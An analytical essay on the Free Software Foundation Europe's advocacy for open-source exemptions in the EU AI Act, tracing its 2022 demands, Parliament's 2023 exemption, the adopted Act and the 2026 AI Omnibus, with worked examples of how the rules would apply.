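# The Free Software Foundation Europe and the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

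## The FSFE, Free Software and how the AI Act works

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its duties fall on the companies and other bodies that bring AI to the European market. Some of those duties do not apply to AI released under a free and open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the work. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that wants people to control the software they use, was one of the groups that backed this exemption during the negotiations.

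The FSFE has been a registered association under German law since 2001. According to its *About* page, it depends on donations and works on public awareness, policy advocacy and legal support. In May 2018 it joined European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups that then had 39 members in 19 countries (EDRi, 2018). It is still a full member, with a vote in the network's general assembly.

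Two FSFE staff members have spoken for it on AI. Alexander Sander, a policy consultant, spent three years as an assistant to a Member of the European Parliament and four years running the Berlin association Digitale Gesellschaft, according to his SFSCON speaker page, *Alexander Sander*. Lina Ceballos, who trained in law and political science, is a project manager in the legal and policy team and contributes to the campaign "Public Money? Public Code!", according to the FSFE's page *Lina Ceballos*.

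### Free Software and public code

The FSFE's *What is Free Software* defines Free Software by four freedoms. Anyone may use the program for any purpose, with no expiry date or geographic limit, study the code without signing a non-disclosure agreement, share copies, and modify the program and publish the improved version. If even one of these freedoms is missing, the FSFE regards the program as proprietary. The licence grants the freedoms, so its text determines whether a program is Free Software, whatever label the program carries. The term "open source" began in 1998 as a marketing campaign for Free Software, which the GNU project had defined in 1986, and the FSFE treats the two terms as synonyms.

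"Free" here refers to freedom, not price. A company may charge for Free Software or sell services around it. Because the licence must permit every purpose, an author cannot prohibit the use of her code in surveillance products without making the program proprietary. Both points matter when legal obligations depend on who is doing business and what the software is for.

The FSFE applied the four freedoms to government spending in "Public Money? Public Code!", a campaign it launched with other groups on 13 September 2017. In an open letter, 31 organisations, including EDRi and the Chaos Computer Club, called for legislation requiring a free licence for software that the public sector pays to have developed. The FSFE's *Public Money?* (2017) argues that administrations often cannot share code with each other even when they paid for all of it, that restrictive licences tie them to one supplier,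 and that outsiders cannot check the code for security holes. Matthias Kirschner, the FSFE's president, said, "If it is public money, it should be public code as well!" The FSFE extended the demand to AI in a 2022 paper, and Sander (2023) repeats it at the end of his slides for *Free Software and AI in Europe*, a talk he gave at the Free Software conference SFSCON.

### What the AI Act regulates, and whom

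Duties under the AI Act grow with risk. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), a guide published by Linux Foundation Europe, sorts AI systems into four groups.

The AI Act first lists prohibited practices, which include social scoring and harmful deception. Since 2 December 2026, they have also included certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented.

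Companies may sell high-risk systems if they first meet the Act's requirements. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. The provider must manage the system's risks, govern the data used to develop it and write technical documentation. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements, before the provider registers it in an EU database and adds the CE marking.

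Article 50 sets disclosure duties for AI systems that interact with people or generate content. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The provider of an image generator must mark the images as artificial in a machine-readable format.

Spam filters and AI in video games belong to the fourth group, systems that pose minimal or no risk. Osborne tells their developers that they have no obligations. This is almost right, but Article 4 requires every provider and deployer to support the AI literacy of their staff.

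The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model. A model's provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that the most capable models, those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, pose "systemic risk". Their providers must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

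These duties depend on the role a person or organisation plays, and they are heavier for providers than for deployers. *Article 3*, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer.

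### From proposal to application

The European Commission published its draft of the Act in April 2021, fourteen months after a White Paper that outlined a possible law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then had to agree on a common text. According to an introductory note to the law, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, they disagreed about many things, including the Act's scope and enforcement, and reached a compromise only in December 2023. Parliament adopted its position on 13 March 2024 and the Council took its decision on 21 May (Springlex, 2024). The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

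After the Act entered into force, its parts were to apply at different times, with most of the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026. By 2025 that date looked hard to meet because the technical standards for complying with the rules were late, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that would supervise companies. The Commission therefore proposed the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, explains that the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, or by set deadlines at the latest. In May 2026 negotiators dropped the link to standards and turned the deadlines into fixed start dates.

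Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The final law, published on EUR-Lex as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the original prohibitions, AI literacy |
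| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, including the disclosure duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on sexual material; marking of output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
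| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until someone changes its design significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In its paper *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi joined eight other organisations in urging Parliament to reject the whole law, partly because this arrangement rewards companies for selling risky systems before the deadline. The FSFE did not sign the paper.

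The Omnibus addresses free software in one of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law but are not binding by themselves. When people get around an image generator's safeguards to make the newly prohibited material, the provider should take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how the system was made available to the public. The recital gives open-source releases as an example, and a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

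### Product law and free code

The AI Act took its vocabulary from the law on ordinary goods. The Austrian regulator RTR points to the Product Safety Regulation and the Medical Devices Regulation as models. In the General Product Safety Regulation, which EUR-Lex (2026) reproduces, "placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The AI Act uses nearly the same words but refers to a provider instead of a manufacturer.

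This works well for a toaster, because one firm makes it, puts its name on it and sells it. That firm knows how the toaster works, can change the design if it proves unsafe, and has income to pay for the tests. Free code often has nobody in that position. Volunteers, foundations and large companies publish in the same online repositories under the same licences, and other people copy the code, alter it and make money from it, often without the author's knowledge.

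Suppose a volunteer publishes a face-matching library, code that estimates whether two photographs show the same person. A company downloads it, connects it to cameras and a database of wanted people, and sells the result to a border police force. The finished product identifies travellers by comparing their faces with the database, without their active involvement. That makes it a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk because Annex III lists it. (A gate that only compares a traveller with the photograph in her own passport performs biometric verification, which the Act treats separately.) The Act clearly makes the company the provider of the border product and the police force its deployer.

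The volunteer's own position is harder to settle. It depends on whether she published the library in the course of a commercial activity, a phrase Article 3 does not define. Supplying it free of charge can still count as placing it on the market. If she wrote the code at weekends, she was presumably not engaged in a commercial activity, but this is less obvious if a firm sends her a monthly donation or she sells support to a few users. A person can also become a provider by "putting into service" a system, which includes supplying it directly to a deployer for first use. The definition of that term does not mention commerce, so on the bare wording, a volunteer who gave a finished system directly to the police under her own name might be a provider even if she did no business.

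If the law put the high-risk duties on her, she could hardly perform them, because she has never seen the cameras or the database and does not know which errors would matter at a border. The company knows all this or can find out. But it needs to understand how the library behaves before it can document its own product, so a law that ignored her would leave unclear what, if anything, she owes the company.

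The Commission's draft contained nothing on Free Software, as Sander noted in his 2023 slides, so the general definitions applied to free code.

The same question arose in two other laws that the EU was negotiating at the time, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products on the EU market (Springlex, 2024). The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for the damage their defective products cause, and its recitals count software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers (Lexaris).

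The Commission had proposed that both laws exempt Free Software "outside the course of a commercial activity". The FSFE opposed this criterion, arguing in *Liability, Interoperability & Free Software in EU* in August 2023 that much software would escape the rules even though people would still deploy it, while smaller and non-profit projects would face major costs. It was especially worried about Parliament's version of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which regular donations from companies, or code contributed by their employees, could make a non-profit project count as commercial.

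The FSFE's own proposal was to move liability from those who develop Free Software to those who deploy it, and to make whoever earns significant money from the deployment responsible for the CE mark. "Deploy" is used more loosely here than in the AI Act, and seems to cover both the company that builds and sells the border product and the police force that runs it. In the example, the proposal would place responsibility on the company, which already has the high-risk duties as provider of the finished system. The volunteer would no longer have to work out whether a monthly donation made her hobby a business.

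## The 2022 demand that publicly financed AI be published as Free Software

The FSFE was discussing AI before it had any demands for the AI Act. In its 2020 podcast episode *SFP#7 Artificial intelligence as Free Software with Vincent Lequertier*, a member researching AI for healthcare explained why AI software should carry a free licence.

In an interview published in December 2021, Lequertier said that developers should publish their AI models for others to reuse, because training them takes so much data, labour and computing power (FSFE, 2021). He also wanted outsiders to check the models for unfairness, which he traced to badly constructed datasets. With Free Software, he said, anyone can do this by reading the source code or by running the AI and analysing its predictions. He thought the reasoning behind "Public Money? Public Code!" applied to AI research too.

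The Commission had invited comments on its draft Act earlier that year. The FSFE's *List of pages tagged "AI"* starts with the Lequertier interview and includes no reply to that consultation. The FSFE may have replied without publicising it, but it made its first known demands about the Act in a short paper for decision-makers, released on 30 March 2022.

### What the paper asked for

Sander and Ceballos (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Software*, give three reasons for releasing AI under free licences. The first is innovation. Researchers can reproduce and build on earlier work, and a public body in one country can adapt what another country already has without paying licence fees. The second is control, because anyone can run and test the AI, and users who may change the software do not depend on one vendor. The third is trust. Predictions can be wrong or discriminatory, so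 people outside the organisation that uses an AI should be able to check it. They call this critical in areas such as credit scoring, self-driving cars, predictive policing and healthcare. In the FSFE's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, Ceballos added that human oversight of AI decisions depends on being able to audit the software.

The paper ends with four demands:

- Public authorities that use AI systems should publish them in a public register, with a description, the version history and the source code. Public procurement should encourage AI that is Free Software.
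- Public research and educational institutions that invent, use or procure AI systems should publish the same information.
- If an AI system uses open data, its code should be publicly available under a free licence.
- There should be public code repositories where people share code and best practices. The paper refers to these when it describes the register.

The demand on public authorities goes further than the original campaign, which concerned software the state pays to have developed. It covers any AI system an authority uses, including off-the-shelf products. A town that licenses a commercial product usually has no right to publish the code, so it would have to find a supplier willing to release it or commission its own system. Yet Sander and Ceballos ask only that procurement "encourage" Free Software, and they do not explain what the town should do if every supplier refuses.

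The open-data demand is even wider because it does not depend on public money. A private company that trained a route planner on a city's published traffic counts would have to release its code. Some companies would do so, but others might stop using open data, which would defeat the purpose.

The paper's demands would have added disclosure duties. None of them would have relieved developers of any obligation in the Act, and the FSFE took up the idea of an exemption only later. In the border police example, the police would have had to publish the source code of their face recognition system. The volunteer who wrote the face-matching library had already published it, and the demands would not have resolved her uncertain legal position.

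### What source code shows about a trained model

Sander and Ceballos argue that AI needs a free licence because people must be able to study the source code and check the predictions. But they accept that a proprietary model can be transparent. A company could, for example, give an auditor confidential access to everything, so a free licence is not strictly necessary for checking an AI. With a free licence, however, critics do not need the company's permission, and anyone who finds a fault can publish a corrected version.

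The paper calls free licences necessary for the widespread use of AI, but "not a sufficient solution". How much they help depends on what else is released with the code.

Suppose a town uses software to rank applicants for housing assistance. In a conventional program, the source code contains the ranking rules, so a reader can find the line that gives extra points to families with children. With a trained model, the source code shows how the developers built and trained the model and how the program handles each application, but the ranking depends largely on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Lequertier compares the source code to the wiring of a mixing desk and the weights to the positions of its knobs.

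A critic who had only the source code might learn that the model considers an applicant's age and previous address, but she could not tell how much a bad address lowers an applicant's ranking. With the weights, she could run the model on pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their address and compare the results. This tests what Lequertier calls individual fairness, meaning that similar people get similar predictions. She would also need a realistic set of applicants to test group fairness, meaning that a minority gets predictions similar to the majority's.

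If she found that the address mattered a great deal, she would probably need the training data to find out why. The data might show that officials used to turn down people from certain districts. Removing the address from the data may not solve the problem, because other details about the applicants can be correlated with it. If she had the training code and the data but no weights, she could train her own model if she could pay for the computing, but it might rank some people differently from the town's model.

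The paper's list of items for the register includes neither weights nor training data. Sander and Ceballos may have taken the weights for granted, since they want authorities to publish the AI systems themselves and argue that everyone could then run and test them, which would be impossible for the town's model without its weights. They are vaguer about data, writing that information about it should be available when AI is used for critical purposes but not including this in their four demands. A town that read the list narrowly could have met it and still left its critics unable to check any ranking.

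Training data is also the hardest part to publish, because the town's old applications contain details about people's income, health and families. Lequertier knew this problem from his own field, where researchers often need an ethics committee's approval to see individual patient records. A free licence cannot remove this privacy problem or the complexity of today's AI systems, which he warned can make transparency hard to obtain.

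### Parliament's resolution of May 2022

While two of its committees were still working on the Act, Parliament was finishing a separate resolution on AI. Its special committee on AI voted on 22 March 2022. According to the FSFE's April newsletter, *AI in EU +++ Open letter to Bundestag +++ Plasma Mobile*, the committee underlined the importance of Free Software by a broad majority. The vote took place eight days before the FSFE released its paper, so the paper cannot explain the committee's support, although the FSFE may have spoken to members earlier.

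The full European Parliament adopted the *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) on 3 May by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The FSFE welcomed it the same day in *European Parliament votes for Free Software in AI resolution* (2022). By the FSFE's account, Parliament wanted public procurement to mandate Free Software "where appropriate" to encourage collaboration across borders. It also presented Free Software as a way to increase investment and innovation in AI.

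This was firmer on procurement than the FSFE's own paper, although "where appropriate" allows many exceptions. The FSFE did not report any support for its other main idea, a register with the source code of AI systems that authorities use. The large majority is also weak evidence of support for Free Software in particular. The committee's motion, as the European Parliament published it, was 58 pages long and dealt with AI in general, so many members will have voted for it for other reasons.

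The resolution was not binding because it came from an own-initiative report, in which the European Parliament states its opinion without making law. Sander therefore asked members to carry their position into the AI Act, and they had until the end of May to table amendments.

### The EU database

The Act creates a public register of high-risk AI systems, but the register does not include source code. *Article 71* requires the European Commission to set up and maintain the register as an EU database that the public can search. *Article 49* requires providers to register systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III before bringing them to market. Public authorities must register before they use such a system.

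The database does not appear to have come from the FSFE's paper. AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint assessment by civil society groups, explains that the transparency duties originally covered only providers. The groups say they persuaded lawmakers to include deployers. EDRi contributed to the assessment, but the FSFE did not.

The table compares the FSFE's proposed register with the entries that the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires.

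| | The FSFE's register | The EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems that public authorities use, and those that public research bodies invent, use or procure | Mainly high-risk systems with the uses in Annex III, public or private |
| Description | Yes | Purpose and functions, with a short account of the data used and the operating logic |
| Version history | Yes | No, only whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled |
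| Source code | Yes | No |
| Weights and training data | Not listed | No |
| Effects on people | Not listed | Summaries of the public authority's assessments of fundamental rights and, where applicable, data protection |

An applicant could look up the town's housing model in the database and see who made it, what it is for, roughly how it works, that the town uses it, and what the town found when it assessed the effects on people's rights. This is useful, and the FSFE had not asked for those assessments. But she could not run the model or test how her address affects the result. The provider can link to further information, which could include a code repository, but does not have to.

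The database is broader than the FSFE's proposal in that it includes high-risk systems that companies sell only to other companies. A private employer who uses one does not have to register, though a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows deployers outside the public sector to do so voluntarily. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. A chatbot on a town's website is normally not high-risk, so it would not be registered at all, whereas the FSFE wanted its source code published.

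The gap is widest for the police and border forces. Providers and authorities must register high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A company that sells a face recognition system to the border police must enter the system's purpose there, but not the short description of its data and logic. AlgorithmWatch and its partners call this exception the database's major shortcoming. The FSFE had used predictive policing as one of its examples of AI that people need to be able to inspect.

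### Registration after the AI Omnibus

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming applications by date. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register the system, so that others can see who has used this exception.

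The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have deleted Article 49(2). The Commission estimated that this would save a company about €100. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (February 2026) reports that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked lawmakers to keep the article. They feared that regulators would struggle to find risky systems whose providers had exempted themselves.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final Omnibus, keeps the registration duty but weakens it by deleting two items from the entry. According to the earlier wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, these were a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and a list of the member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on and document its assessment, which national authorities can request.

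A journalist can see that a company claims its software performs a narrow procedural task, but not how the company reached that conclusion or whether the software is on sale in her country. EDRi and its partners objected that the lack of country information makes systems hard to track across member states. Entries from public authorities do not supply the missing information, because authorities have to register their use only of high-risk systems.

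The Omnibus also left it unclear when the duty to register under Article 49 begins. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49 is in the fifth section and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, Henning (2026) had reported in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. Companies could argue that they have nothing to register before December 2027, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. If that argument fails, they are already required to register in a database that does not yet exist.

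## The exemption Parliament voted in 2023

Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs wrote the first version of an open-source exemption. The internal market and civil liberties committees were in charge of the AI Act, so the legal affairs committee could only advise them. It approved its opinion, drafted by the German centre-right member Axel Voss, by 17 votes to one on 5 September 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). In a master's thesis, *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schranz (2023) reviewed 29 official papers on the Act and found no explicit mention of open source before this opinion.

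The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have kept open-source AI systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or offered them on the market for payment. Payment for technical support or for running the system as an online service would have counted. Whoever put the system into service would have taken over the provider's obligations.

In the border police example, the company would have had those obligations, and the volunteer would have had none as long as her face-matching library was a free download. But if she had sold support to a few users, she would have lost the exemption, even if nobody used the library for anything risky.

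The Council adopted its position in December 2022 without an open-source exemption. In Parliament, the two lead committees had a nearly final text by 23 March 2023. That draft is attached to Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), a letter that eight organisations sent to four members working on the Act. The committees adopted their report on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. The full Parliament voted in favour on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

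| | Legal affairs opinion, September 2022 | Draft of 23 March 2023 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | Open-source AI systems, including data and trained models | Free and open-source AI components | AI components under free and open-source licences |
| What ends the exemption | Putting the system into service, or taking payment for it or for related services | Marketing the component, or putting it into service, as part of certain regulated systems | The same |
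| Foundation models | No special rule | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Duty to help companies that build on the work | Not addressed separately | None, according to an article and a recital | None, according to a recital only |

### What the exemption covered

The exemption is in Article 2(5e) of the amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal. Under this article, the Act would not apply to "AI components provided under free and open-source licences" unless a provider marketed them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system, a system for a prohibited practice, or a system with disclosure duties, such as a chatbot or a deepfake generator. Its final sentence excluded foundation models.

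Parliament did not define "component". Recital 12a refers to software and data, "including models", so the volunteer's code, a set of weights or a training dataset would count. It is less clear whether a complete AI system would. Parliament had replaced the legal affairs committee's word "systems" with "components", but under another of its recitals, an AI system can be a component of a larger one.

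The licences in recital 12a let people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the work, which matches the FSFE's four freedoms. A licence that prohibited surveillance would probably not have qualified.

Recital 12b explains when a developer is doing business. Developing a component collaboratively, or making it available in an open repository, should not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. But a developer might be engaged in a commercial activity if she did any of the following:

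- charged a price for the component, except in a transaction between micro-enterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million)
- charged a price for technical support
- provided a software platform through which she made money from other services
- used personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

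The list does not mention donations or contributions from company employees, which worried the FSFE in the Cyber Resilience Act. The word "might" leaves open whether other kinds of income would count.

Even a clearly commercial developer could keep the exemption, because under Article 2(5e) the Act applies only if the component is also part of a regulated system. A firm could sell free software that sorts apples by size, for example, and remain exempt. Open Future and its co-signatories read the draft more strictly and list all commercially deployed open-source systems as excluded from the exemption. That reading would fit the legal affairs committee's version better than Article 2(5e). The difference matters little in practice, because the Act imposes almost no obligations on software like the apple sorter.

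The volunteer would have been much safer under this text. She could publish the library in a repository and accept a monthly donation, and even selling support would not make it a high-risk system. But if she gave a finished identification system directly to the police, she might still be putting it into service, because recital 12b protects publication in a repository, not delivery to a particular user.

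The company could also have demanded a written agreement from the volunteer. Parliament's Article 28(2a) required the provider of a high-risk system to make one with anyone who supplied components for it, setting out what information and help the supplier would give. Recital 12c says that developers of free components should not have to meet such requirements. The March draft had also put this exception in Article 28, where it would have been binding, but the adopted article left it out. To refuse, she would have had to rely on the recital or argue that Article 2(5e) already exempted her.

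Recital 12c instead encourages developers to publish model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model or a dataset. In a model card for the face-matching library, the volunteer could give error rates for different groups of people and warn that nobody had tested the library on poor camera images. The same card would serve everyone who builds on the library.

### Foundation models

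Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The definition had no threshold for size or computing power, so it could cover a university's small language model as well as the model behind a commercial chatbot.

Article 28b set the duties for these models and applied them expressly to models under free licences. Before bringing a model to market, the provider had to:

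- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check the data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model throughout development, with independent experts involved
- write technical documentation and instructions, and keep the documentation available for ten years
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in the EU database.

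Providers also had to limit energy use once standards existed. Those whose models generated text, images or other content needed safeguards against illegal output and had to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

The April letter asked Parliament to delete the sentence excluding these models from the exemption, but Parliament kept it. The letter's main example was EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes language models for others to study. For one project, EleutherAI had released 154 models for each of 16 architectures. According to the letter, Article 28b would require almost 2,500 entries in the EU database for this project alone.

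Paul Keller of Open Future, a group that advocates openness in digital policy, analysed the result on the day of the committee vote. In *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), he argues that only the largest companies could easily meet these duties and doubts that the exemption covers much beyond components that do nothing on their own. This seems too pessimistic, because a narrow model such as the apple sorter works on its own and would be exempt. But the exemption offered very little for the language and image models that most people were arguing about in 2023.

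Keller also noticed a conflict between Article 28b and recital 12b. The article's duties began when a provider made a model available on the market or put it into service, but under the recital, publishing a component in an open repository was neither. A group that only uploaded a free model could therefore argue that its duties never began. A regulator could answer that Article 28b explicitly mentioned free licences and that a recital cannot override an article. Both readings are plausible, so a developer would not have known which to follow.

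He proposed giving every foundation model, including free ones, some basic duties, and adding further duties for models that companies sell or deploy at scale. Open Future and the other signatories of the April letter had instead wanted free foundation models back in the exemption.

### The FSFE's principle

On 23 March 2023, the date on the committees' draft, the FSFE published *EU: Proposed liability rules will harm Free Software* (2023). It dealt mainly with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the FSFE argued that under the AI Act too, responsibility should lie with the companies that profit from deployment. The FSFE asked lawmakers to replace the concept of "commercial activity" with one based on deployment, and to exempt non-profits and micro-enterprises.

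A test based on commercial activity works badly for Free Software, because foundations have revenue and companies pay some contributors. If such support made a project commercial, the project might be legally safer refusing money for security work.

The FSFE proposed basing the exemption on who earns money from the finished product instead of how the project is funded. It would exempt foundations because they are non-profits, with no stated limit on revenue. Companies deploying the software could carry out the procedure for the CE mark themselves, share the work with other companies or pay the project to do it. The FSFE said these companies should also contribute their improvements back. It considered a dedicated fund for small projects and a score showing how much a company invests in the security of the Free Software it uses, but thought neither could be ready soon enough.

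This solves the funding problem but leaves others. The FSFE did not say how much a company must earn before it benefits "significantly". There may also be no company that profits, for example if a town uses free components to build its own model for ranking housing applicants. Parliament's text covers this case better because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, which would make the town the provider.

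A more basic objection is that the company using a model may be unable to correct what its developer did. Schranz found this argument in reports by two research organisations, ALLAI and AI Now, which wanted duties for the original developers of general-purpose models. The developer chooses the data and the design, and these choices affect every system that others build on the model. A free licence lets the company inspect and modify what it receives, but this helps little if the company lacks the training data or the money to retrain the model. The FSFE did not discuss this problem in its March statement. It wrote the statement with the Cyber Resilience Act in mind, and a company can usually fix a security hole in ordinary code without rebuilding the whole program.

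### The FSFE's description of the vote

The FSFE welcomed the committee vote the same day. In its statement, *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation* (2023), Sander said that responsibility should lie with "the companies that profit from it on the market", and that the same principle must be written into the two liability laws. The statement describes non-profits and small projects "up to the size of micro-enterprises" as largely exempt. After the plenary vote, the FSFE's *EU: Majority for AI Act* called this a "far-reaching exemption", a description the FSFE repeated in August.

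Describing the exemption as one for non-profits does not fit the text very well. Neither Article 2(5e) nor recitals 12a to 12c mention non-profits, and recital 12a names small and medium-sized companies, start-ups, academic research and individuals as the main beneficiaries. A non-profit that published a component without charge would be protected, but so would a large corporation that did the same. A non-profit that charged for support could be engaged in a commercial activity. EleutherAI's non-profit status would not have exempted its language models from Article 28b.

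The FSFE's summary also overstates the exception for micro-enterprises. Two micro-enterprises could sell a component to each other without the sale counting as commercial, but the exception would not cover a sale of the same component to a bank. It is unclear whether it covers fees for support. Most small developers would still have been exempt, but because of what they published rather than their size. The summary is closer to what the FSFE had requested in March than to what Parliament adopted.

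None of the three statements mentions that the exemption excluded foundation models. This is a serious omission, because the other open-source groups had made the exclusion their main complaint. Sander quoted recitals 12a to 12c in full on his conference slides that November, but not Article 2(5e), which contains the exclusion. He may have explained the exclusion in the talk. Someone who relied on the FSFE's written statements would have thought that a non-profit releasing a free language model was exempt.

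### Who moved the text

The FSFE later described its role modestly. In its 2025 podcast episode *Policy and EU*, a speaker says "we also worked on this exemption back in the days" and compares this to the FSFE's work on the two liability laws. In March 2023, the FSFE reported that it had presented its position at a public hearing in Parliament, so at least some members could have heard it.

The timing gives little support for a larger FSFE role. The FSFE's 2022 paper did not ask for an exemption. Six months before the FSFE's request of March 2023, the legal affairs committee had proposed moving the provider's duties to whoever puts a system into service. When the FSFE published that request, the lead committees' draft already contained nearly everything Parliament would adopt. Parliament also kept the phrase "commercial activity", which the FSFE wanted to remove, and did not add the general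 exemptions for non-profits and micro-enterprises.

Two weeks after the plenary vote on AI, the FSFE issued a press release titled *Cyber Resilience Act: First committee backs FSFE demand to protect Free Software*. Its 2023 statements on the AI Act did not claim that lawmakers had backed an FSFE demand. Even for the Cyber Resilience Act, Lasota's *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments* credits several free software organisations together with changing the law.

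Other organisations left more evidence of lobbying on AI specifically. The signatories of the April letter included GitHub, the code-sharing platform owned by Microsoft, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EleutherAI, LAION (a Hamburg non-profit that publishes training data), Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe and Open Future also signed, but the FSFE did not.

Like the FSFE, they wanted volunteers to be able to share code without becoming providers. But the FSFE started from liability for software in general, while they were concerned with AI models and the platforms where people publish them. The letter argued that GitHub and Hugging Face users needed to know that sharing a component is not the same as marketing it. GitHub's position paper that February (GitHub, 2023) had proposed wording for another recital, under which companies engaged in the "commercial supply"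 of software and models should cooperate with providers. Recital 12c uses different wording to protect developers of free software from similar demands.

In a separate paper, a coalition of open-source groups also asked for permission to test AI in real-world conditions, which Parliament's research exemption did not allow. According to ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?*, the coalition suggested allowing only small tests with enough documentation and transparency towards users.

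Schranz analysed ten published texts on open source and the Act, including two from GitHub and one each from LAION, Mozilla and Open Future. None came from the FSFE, but her search may have missed its texts, because she found her first ones by searching for "AI Act" and "open-source", and the FSFE usually writes "Free Software". She also criticises the idea that the open-source community and large technology companies are two separate camps, because large companies contribute heavily to open-source projects.

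It is not clear that these groups influenced the text either. The oldest text in Schranz's sample that argues for sparing open-source developers is a blog post by Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, dated 24 August 2022, less than two weeks before the legal affairs committee voted. GitHub's first text in the sample dates from October. The April letter's one specific request failed, and Article 28 lost its protection for free developers after the March draft. The legal affairs committee introduced the exemption and the lead committees rewrote it, but the published record does not show whose arguments persuaded them.

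## The exemption in the adopted Act and the FSFE's assessment of it

The negotiators who agreed the final Act in December 2023 replaced Parliament's exemption with separate rules for AI systems, their components and general-purpose models. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024), the subject was controversial until the end. Some argued that regulating open-source AI would stifle innovation and the sharing of knowledge, while others feared that unrestricted access to models would cause security problems.

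### AI systems

Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless a provider places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (disclosure duties). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the AI Omnibus did not change Article 2(12).

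The systems that remain exempt are mostly ones like the apple sorter, whose providers have almost no duties under the Act anyway. The main duty they avoid is AI literacy, which the Omnibus has weakened. Companies do not have to guarantee that their staff reach any particular level. The exemption may spare the firm that sells the apple sorter one short training course. Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in another guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), which seems right. Its main benefit is certainty, because someone who writes a harmless free program does not have to work out whether a donation makes her a provider.

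Article 50 removes much of the relief for generative AI, because free chatbots and image generators have the same disclosure duties as proprietary ones.

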